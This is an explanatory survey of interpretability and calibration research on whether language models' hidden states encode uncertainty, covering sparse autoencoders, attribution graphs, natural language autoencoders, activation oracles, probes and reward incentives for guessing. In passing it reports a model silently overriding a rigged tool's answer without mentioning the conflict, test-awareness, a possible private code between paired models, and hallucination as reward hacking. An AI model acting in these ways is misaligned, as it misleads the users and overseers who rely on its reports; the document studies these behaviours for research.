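loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

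The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise training could shrink it by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. To find out what a feature represented, Templeton and colleagues looked at the inputs that activated it most. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Others responded to sarcasm or errors in code. Changing a feature's strength often changed the model's output in a way that fitted the feature's apparent meaning.

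"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for lying and deception but warns that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Similarly, a feature that responds to stories about hesitant people may be unrelated to whether the model lacks a fact.

Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65% of the largest sparse autoencoder's features never activated, and about 12 million features did. Rarer concepts also seemed to need a larger autoencoder to get their own feature, which is a drawback for studying how a model handles obscure names.

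The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, but the uncertainty signal could be in the variance they missed. If a model's variance were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each direction would account for about 0.02% of it, so an SAE could lose a direction that tracked uncertainty and its overall score would barely change.

### Whether the parts are the right ones

An SAE can reconstruct a hidden state perfectly from the wrong parts. Suppose a model has one feature for France and another for capital cities, with directions at right angles, and that a hidden state of (3, 4) contains the first at strength 3 and the second at strength 4. An SAE could rebuild this state exactly from those two directions, with a sparsity penalty of 7λ, or from the single direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5, with a penalty of 5λ. If the combination is common enough to get its own entry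 in the dictionary, training will favour a "capital of France" feature that the model does not use.

Barez and colleagues list several related faults. In splitting, a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones, typically as the dictionary grows. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, so the general one stops responding to them. A general feature for doubt might then fail to respond to topics that have their own features. Retraining the SAE from different random starting values can also change the dictionary, so a doubt feature found in one SAE might not appear in the next.

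*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstruct their input well also find the correct features, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real hidden states may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result shows that explained variance does not prove an SAE has found the right features.

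Another test of SAEs is whether they help with a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes and other simple methods that did not use SAEs. An SAE can't add information to a hidden state, but its features might make the relevant information easier to learn from limited data. The comparison therefore used conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

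In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they wanted SAEs to outperform other methods. Early results repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline. This makes earlier successes against weak baselines less convincing.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being. Both groups started with a known target, so an SAE may still be useful for suggesting a target that nobody had thought of. For a developer who already has labelled right and wrong answers, a plain probe is the better choice.

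### Tracing a computation

An SAE describes the hidden state at one layer but doesn't show how the model computed it. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are meant to trace the steps between a prompt and the next token.

The method starts with a replacement model, in which a more readable network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original's MLPs. The transcoder has sparse features like those of an SAE, but it reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the MLPs at that layer and later ones will add, rather than reconstructing its input.

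The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They copy the attention weights and rescaling factors from the original model's run, then add the remaining error at each layer. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the copied weights and factors are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear and easy to calculate. The graph shows the features and the effects between them, and the researchers remove the parts that contribute little.

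In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another, since it takes the attention weights as given. A graph can also contain large error terms, which no feature explains. If a model's doubt about an answer came mainly from the attention weights or the error terms, the graph would show the effect of that doubt but not the reason for it.

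Another approach is to train a model that is easier to trace from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could then isolate small circuits whose parts often matched recognisable concepts.

At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights were easier to understand but predicted text less well. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult. The smaller Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights, at least 80 times as many. So a developer who wants to know when an existing large model is unsure can't simply replace it with a readable one.

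### Descriptions in words

SAEs and attribution graphs produce lists of features that people still have to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces a few short paragraphs instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser writes a description of a hidden state, and the reconstructor predicts the hidden state from that description alone.

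The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the hidden state replaces the embedding of a placeholder token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study and applies a learned linear map, plus a constant, to its last token's vector.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because they have never received a hidden state in place of a word. For the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet broke off. The verbaliser learned to write these descriptions from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden states from the descriptions.

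The second stage needs no example descriptions. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty for changing the verbaliser too much helps keep its text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average hidden state and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. The descriptions also became more informative about things the researchers already knew, such as the user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions.

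The two models could develop a private code, in which a description means one thing to a person and another to the reconstructor. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Editing the descriptions could also change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed hidden states from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own hidden state. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.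 The steering worked only about half the time and some of the endings were odd, but the result is still better evidence of a plan than the description alone.

NLAs also produce false statements at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly level during training. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's output included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. However, these checks compared statements about the input text with the text itself, which would not work for a statement that the model is unsure.

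Hedging words in an NLA's output need careful interpretation because of the first stage of training. The instructions to Opus 4.5 suggested using words such as "often" and "typically" where the model would face uncertainty. Opus 4.5 had the text but not the hidden state, so it had to guess where the model would be uncertain. An NLA could have learned to hedge in the same places, whether or not the hidden state contained any uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

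NLAs also require a lot of computation. The second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for a model with 27 billion parameters. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing the seven hidden states at one layer for "What is the capital of France?" would take about 3,500 tokens, far more than sampling ten short answers.

### Asking questions about a hidden state

An activation oracle is a language model that answers specific questions about another model's hidden states, such as "Is the model unsure?" Researchers train it on examples with known answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes training on about a million such examples. Each oracle in the study takes the hidden states of a prompt's last ten tokens, rescales them, and adds them to its own hidden states at ten placeholder tokens.

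Asking an oracle a direct question is convenient, but the wording can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that simply rewording the question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. An oracle asked whether a model is unsure might say yes because the question the model is answering sounds difficult.

An oracle would be more useful if it gave low confidence to its bad readings. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether oracles do this, using models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle had to identify the word from 20 possibilities by reading the model's hidden states. Without the hidden states, it could have been right at most one time in 20. The researchers tested four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each confidence measure.

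| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Scores for all 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The oracles' written confidence was not a useful measure of their reliability. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. In one pair of examples, another gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer, although agreement among the samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The oracle's output probabilities therefore contained information about its reliability that its written confidence did not.

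Scoring the 20 possible words worked best, but it requires a list that includes the right answer. For a question about doubt, the list could be just "sure" and "unsure". An oracle can be very confident that a model is unsure and still be wrong, though, and these results can't show that it would answer correctly, because the experiment measured confidence in readings of a secret word.

### Hidden states as lists of words

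A less compute-intensive method translates a hidden state into single words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. The oldest version, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works poorly in early layers, which represent information differently from the last layer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with what they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. They calculated how small changes to a hidden state affect the last layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the tables over 1,000 prompts. With J as the average table for a layer and U as the unembedding matrix, the readout is:

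lens(h) = softmax(U·norm(Jh))

One method translates a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts identifies words that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, even if they don't appear in the current answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the model wrote the word. Swapping the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby".

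Only about 25 of these word directions were meaningfully active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden state. But they affected the model's answers more than this small share suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's full direction into the part made of word directions, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. When they swapped the word-direction part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. They had scaled both changes to the same size.

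Removing the most active word directions barely changed performance on multiple-choice questions but greatly reduced it on two-step reasoning problems and free-response trivia questions. The model therefore seems to use these directions only in some tasks.

If "unsure" appeared in a readout, a researcher would have some reason to suspect doubt, but the readout is only a list, so it wouldn't show whether the doubt concerned the answer, the question or a character in the text. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't interpret some readouts, and that readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A researcher could conclude even less from the absence of "unsure", because at least 90% of the variance lies outside what the method reads.

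### When a description counts as verified

The methods above rely on different tests, some of which give little evidence about whether a description is true. Suppose an NLA outputs, "The text asks for the capital of France. The model is unsure of the answer." The reconstructor might recover most of the hidden state from the first sentence, so the second could be false without lowering the score much. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection to reconstruction as a test and contrasts NLAs with the Dallas example, in which changing the Texas features could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

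Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Reconstruction is therefore somewhat sensitive to truth, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later showed that reconstruction can be a weak test. The true account of a hidden state beat accounts of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify a hidden state but not reliable enough to show whether the model was unsure.

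Better training may reduce the problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbaliser to describe the whole range of hidden states that would fit its text, rather than a single one. This limited the growth of unsupported claims in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also developed some extensions that reduce false claims and others that let an NLA use several layers and tokens. They tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as identifying whether a hint had misled the model. Every score improved early in training, but long training could lower some of the auditing scores, so a rising reconstruction score does not reliably show when to stop training.

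Checking a description with a different method is slower but more convincing. In one case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, and that they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. Both methods could still make the same mistake, but one model's habit of writing plausible text is less likely to explain their agreement.

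To test a claim about doubt, researchers could first compare questions on facts the model has seen often with similar questions on facts it has rarely or never seen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test for whether a model suspects that it is being tested. When they made test prompts more realistic, suspicion appeared in the NLA's reports less often or equally often. When they changed the hidden states directly, the reports changed in the expected direction. They concluded that the rate of such reports rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% chance to being tested.

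## What training leads a model to encode about its own uncertainty

Whether a hidden state encodes uncertainty depends on what training rewards. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text, none of which is labeled "known" or "unknown". To predict well, the model must still represent how spread out the possible next tokens are. Training rewards it less for representing why they are spread out, and not at all for representing errors that its training text never contradicts.

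### Why prediction rewards accurate probabilities

For each token in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose "yes" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "no" follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is:

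loss(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

| Probability given to "yes" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The slope of this function is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The loss is lowest when the model gives the true frequency, and more than twice as high when the model is nearly certain. In general, the loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus a gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one. In this example the entropy is 0.611, and the gap at q = 0.9 is 0.154.

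Long passages rarely repeat, so a model can't count what follows each one and has to treat many contexts alike. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the model should still end up calibrated. If the texts to which it gives more than a certain probability make up a larger share of its output than of the training distribution, scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make that change has therefore not reached a minimum. The argument covers a single cut-off, so it doesn't guarantee low calibration error at every level of confidence.

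Measurements fit the theory. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that recalibrating 45 openly available model checkpoints lowered the loss on new text by less than 0.34%. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that the penalty models incurred was 0–4% higher than their own probabilities implied, whether they had 16 tokens of context or about 100 kilobytes. An average like this could hide overconfidence on some subjects if underconfidence on others offsets it.

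Since the last hidden state determines the logits, it has to encode how the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Encoding this spread doesn't make the model knowledgeable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that knows almost nothing but is perfectly calibrated, because it ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language.

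### From tokens to claims

The probabilities that training calibrates are for tokens, while a user wants to know whether a claim is true. Suppose someone asks a model when a minor poet died, and it gives four possible replies these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "1874" | 0.30 |
| "In 1874" | 0.25 |
| "He died in 1874" | 0.20 |
| "1875" | 0.25 |

Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing. This gives the claim that he died in 1874 a probability of 0.75, although no single reply has a probability above 0.30. If the model begins with "In", the probability of "1874" as the next token is 1, because every reply in the table that starts with "In" continues that way. Someone reading token probabilities could therefore find 0.30 or 1 for the same claim, depending on the wording. *U-Space* (2026) mentions one correction, claim-conditioned probability,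 which separates doubt about a claim from variation in how the model expresses it.

The token-by-token objective does not obviously make the total of 0.75 meaningful. Yet *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have only been pretrained, are remarkably well calibrated on the meanings of their answers. The finding is about confidence computed by sampling, and other kinds of confidence may behave differently.

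Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.75 to 1874 as the year a poet died. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, 0.75 is the probability that text like its training text would give that date. It is also the probability that the poet died in 1874 only if that text is reliable.

### Two reasons for the same 50%

A calibrated model assigns 50% to each side of the fair coin and 50% to each of the engraver's two possible villages. Its average loss is log 2, or 0.693, in both cases, so the loss on a single answer does not train it to represent the difference between them.

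Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) separate the two cases in *Experts Don't Cheat* by training a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, one after the other. Seeing the first toss of a fair coin doesn't help predict the second. With the engraver, two people who know the answer will name the same village, so the first answer determines the second. They compare seeing the first answer to copying from a neighbour, which only helps a student who doesn't already know the answer.

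They turn the comparison into two measures. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y, and p(y|y) the probability of getting y again after seeing it once:

epistemic variance = p(y) × [p(y|y) − p(y)]

epistemic confidence = p(y) / p(y|y)

The table adds a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, where the model can't tell which.

| | Fair coin | Coin with unknown bias | Engraver's village |
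|---|---|---|---|
| p(y) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p(y\|y) | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Epistemic confidence | 1 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Johnson and colleagues proved that, for a model calibrated on pairs, the variance equals the average squared distance between the model's probability and the true one. The model gives the biased coin a 0.5 probability of heads, and the true probability is always 0.4 away from that, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. They also proved that the chance of giving an answer the true source would never give is at most one minus the confidence. For the engraver, this bound is 0.5, which is exactly how often a guess between two villages fails.

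To test the method on language, researchers trained a small transformer to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Many statements about a digit are true, so the model might give one a low probability because it doesn't know the digit or just because there are many other true things to say. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the theoretical limit. However, the model's calibration on pairs was imperfect, and the confidence measure, which should never exceed 1, occasionally reached 10,000 or more when the sampled first answer was malformed.

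The method also did better than disagreement between separately trained networks, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On ambiguous photographs, the predictions of eight networks had a variance of 0.014, but their actual squared error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the error rose to 0.148 while the variance stayed at 0.014. Disagreement misses the error that the networks share, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the invisible part of epistemic uncertainty. They find that this shared error shrinks faster than disagreement as language models grow.

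Ordinary training text contains something similar to pairs of independent answers. For example, an article may give an engraver's birthplace in its first sentence and again at the end. Copying the first mention helps a model predict the second, but copying one coin toss wouldn't help it predict the next. Representing whether a question has a fixed answer can therefore lower a model's pretraining loss, though a probe may not be able to read that representation.

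### Reading the difference from hidden states

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, first checked that a transformer can learn when to copy an answer from its prompt. They trained one on invented questions, each containing a marker that showed whether its answer was fixed or redrawn each time. When they put an answer in the prompt, the model copied it for fixed-answer questions, even if it was wrong, and ignored it for the others.

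Real text has no such marker, so for the main experiment Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They collected tokens from new Wikipedia articles where the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If a 30-billion-parameter model was almost certain about the same token, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled it aleatoric. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden states.

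The probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the best cut-off on the small model's own entropy. The researchers had restricted that entropy to a narrow range, which removed most of its predictive value, and had balanced the two classes by the preceding token. The hidden states therefore carried information about the large model's certainty that the small model's entropy did not. The same probe scored 0.82 on code. The task was easier than a practical one, though, because it left out tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. When a similar experiment with a 65-billion-parameter model included such tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

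The labels also limit what the probe can learn. If neither model knows where the engraver was born, the procedure labels the question aleatoric, like the coin. The probe may also just be detecting that the text calls for a date or a name, which usually has one right answer. That is still useful, since a spread-out prediction suggests missing knowledge when only one answer is right. But in that case, the evidence that the model doesn't know the answer would come from the entropy rather than the probe.

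Ahdritz and colleagues tried a second test that needs no probe. They gave the model a passage followed by one of its own candidate tokens, then repeated the passage and measured how readily the model copied the candidate. The model should copy more readily when it lacks knowledge. On LLaMA 7B, the test reached an AUROC of about 0.7 with a marker between the two passages to suggest separate documents, but only 0.56 without it. On the Pythia models, the test did no better than entropy alone, so selective copying is at best an unreliable sign of missing knowledge in real models.

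### Early evidence of self-knowledge and the effect of later training

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who introduced P(True), also trained large models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Ahdritz and colleagues report that the predictions were very accurate on questions like those in training and still informative on other kinds, where larger models did better. The models' confidence also tended to rise when the prompt included a relevant hint. This last result is the most interesting because a hint should have little effect on a prediction based only on how hard a question's subject usually is.

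Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers put models through much more post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers and has no built-in reason to preserve calibration. Return to the example in which "yes" is right 70% of the time. A model that says "yes" with probability q and earns one point for a right answer earns on average:

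0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, so the same facts that led to a probability of 70% in pretraining now lead to certainty. Practical training methods include other terms that limit the change, but its direction matches OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that training on human preferences can also make a model's language more overconfident.

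Newer models differ widely in how often they answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified invented species of microbe and could answer "NA". The share of invented species that a model classified anyway ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The test measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether the Llama model encoded internally that the names were unfamiliar.

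The second possibility, that post-training distorts a model's output confidence without removing the information behind it, is a reason to look at hidden states. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained linear probes to predict correctness in models with and without instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. They conclude that tuning improves the probes' predictions. Averaged over their 16 sets of questions, the probes' accuracy rose from 69% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at 72% for Qwen3-14B. These figures use the best layer for each set, which probably inflates them all. They are better evidence that probes can still predict correctness after instruction tuning than that tuning improves the predictions.

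### Whether grading teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why models guess instead of declining to answer. The first part builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and covers facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen, and a model cannot work out an unseen birthday by reasoning.

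A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of 365 dates the same probability. It would be calibrated, but almost any date it sampled would be wrong. The output distribution is very spread out for such errors, so output confidence should be enough to detect them without a probe.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.75 a mistake loses three points, so answering with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and answering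 with 80% confidence has one of 0.2.

Grading also affects whether training encourages a model to represent its uncertainty. If only right answers earn points, the best response is the most likely answer, whether its probability is 30% or 90%, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to distinguish the two cases. If wrong answers lose points, the distinction matters because declining to answer can score better than giving an answer that is probably wrong.

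Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of grading on four leading models of the time. As a safeguard, they had the model answer twice and decline if the answers conflicted. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when the grading subtracted a point for each mistake, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only above 75% confidence, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question, which means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

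This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but weaker evidence that they caused existing models to guess. Models might also guess because they can't tell what they know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the original analysis includes both causes without separating them empirically. The paper compares questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable questions, so that the model's ability to answer stays about the same while the honest response changes.

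*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, where a common reward for mathematics problems gives zero to any response without the right number. It also notes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open-ended questions. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, but a blind guess at a birthday earns almost nothing, so a model has very little incentive to guess a birthday unless it has some idea of the answer.

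If the incentive explanation is right, changing the reward should change the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining to answer substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the conclusion in OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline when uncertain. However, this can only prevent errors about which the model is uncertain.

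### Falsehoods that leave no trace

No probe, however flexible, can distinguish a fact from an error if the training text would be the same in either case. For example, all the training text might say that a certain engraver was born in Ghent, either because he was or because every source repeats an old mistake and he was born in Bruges. Training with the same settings and the same random choices would produce the same weights in both cases, and therefore the same hidden states for any question, so a probe would give "Ghent" the same score whether it was true or false. More training on the same text would only make the model more certain.

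The argument requires that nothing else in the training data counts against the claim. If parish records in that data place the engraver's family in Bruges, the two worlds can be told apart, and a model could in principle represent the conflict. Whether it does depends on whether representing the conflict helped it predict the text.

Many popular misconceptions are of this second kind. The claim that people use 10% of their brains appears in a great deal of text, but so do corrections. If 80% of the relevant passages repeated the claim, 20% corrected it, and nothing earlier in the text distinguished them, a calibrated model would give the claim a probability of 80%, and its output would show the doubt. But corrections tend to appear in recognisable places, such as fact-checking articles. A model could then give the claim 95% in the style of a self-help book and 5% in the style of a fact-check,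 and be calibrated in both. Its weights would contain the correction, but the training objective doesn't require its hidden states in the self-help context to reflect it. Asking the question in several styles would be one way to test whether the model has learned both answers.

Corrections don't always work, even when they appear next to the falsehood. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents about false facts, with notices at the top that the contents were false. The notices weakened the models' acceptance of egregious falsehoods but made no difference for more plausible ones. The experiments measured what the models believed, so the hidden states might still contain some record of the notices, but any such record was too weak or too isolated to change the answers.

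A probe trained on answers that people have checked could still flag some falsehoods that the model repeats consistently. It might learn, for example, that the model often answers questions about folk wisdom wrongly, or that it tends to include a fact strongly associated with a name in answers where that fact doesn't belong. The probe would rely on people's labels to learn which answers are wrong, so it would have no way to detect a mistake that the labellers shared with the model.

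## Correlational studies that predict errors from hidden states

In a correlational study, researchers record a model's hidden states and its mistakes, without changing either, and check whether a probe can predict the mistakes from the hidden states. Most published probes do much better than guessing, with AUROCs typically between 0.7 and 0.95. These figures aren't all directly comparable, because they come from different tasks, such as recognising a false answer that someone else wrote and predicting whether a model will get a question wrong.

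### The standard procedure

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) followed a typical procedure with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first collected questions, including about 60,000 from TriviaQA. They chose question sets that the models answered with middling accuracy, because a probe needs many examples of both right and wrong answers to learn from. They avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right option without knowing the answer.

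Each model then answered every question once, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, so the labels for the same question can differ between models.

They gave the probe the hidden state at the last token of the question, where attention can draw on the whole question but the model hasn't started its answer. They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions for choosing a layer, because choosing the one with the best score on the test questions would have meant choosing partly for luck. They tried every second layer, or every fourth in the larger models. Probes on early layers did poorly. Performance levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end.

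Finally, they divided the remaining questions into five parts, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been used for testing, then averaged the AUROCs.

### Two ways to fit the probe

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the simplest fitting method, the difference of means. It averages the hidden states for right answers, averages those for wrong answers, and takes the direction from one average to the other:

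w = mean of h (right) − mean of h (wrong)

score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score means that the hidden state lies on the "right" side.

The other common method is logistic regression. It uses the sigmoid formula for a linear probe, p = sigmoid(w·h + b), and chooses w and b to minimise:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The label y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the sum penalises the probe for giving a low probability to the true label. The last term, scaled by λ, keeps the probe's weights small.

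The two methods can give very different results. Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers and that a model has given three right and three wrong answers:

| Answer | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.88 |
| Right | (3, 2) | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Right | (5, 4) | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| Wrong | (0, 0) | −2.5 | 0.12 |
| Wrong | (2, 2) | −0.5 | 0.12 |
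| Wrong | (4, 4) | 1.5 | 0.12 |

The right answers average (3, 2) and the wrong ones (2, 2), so the difference of means is (1, 0). A probe in that direction uses only the first number and puts six of the nine right–wrong pairs in the correct order, for an AUROC of 0.67. With a light penalty, logistic regression finds weights close to (4, −4) and a bias close to −2, which separate the answers perfectly. If the second number represented the topic, and the first represented the topic plus a small amount for right answers, subtracting the second from the first would leave only that amount.

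Logistic regression can use such relationships, but it has to estimate them across thousands of dimensions, so it needs more data than the difference of means. Using the difference of means, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from more than 48,000.

### The first probes for truth and error

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth without labels. They gave models pairs of contradictory statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so they searched for a probe whose two scores added up to 1 and were far from 0.5.

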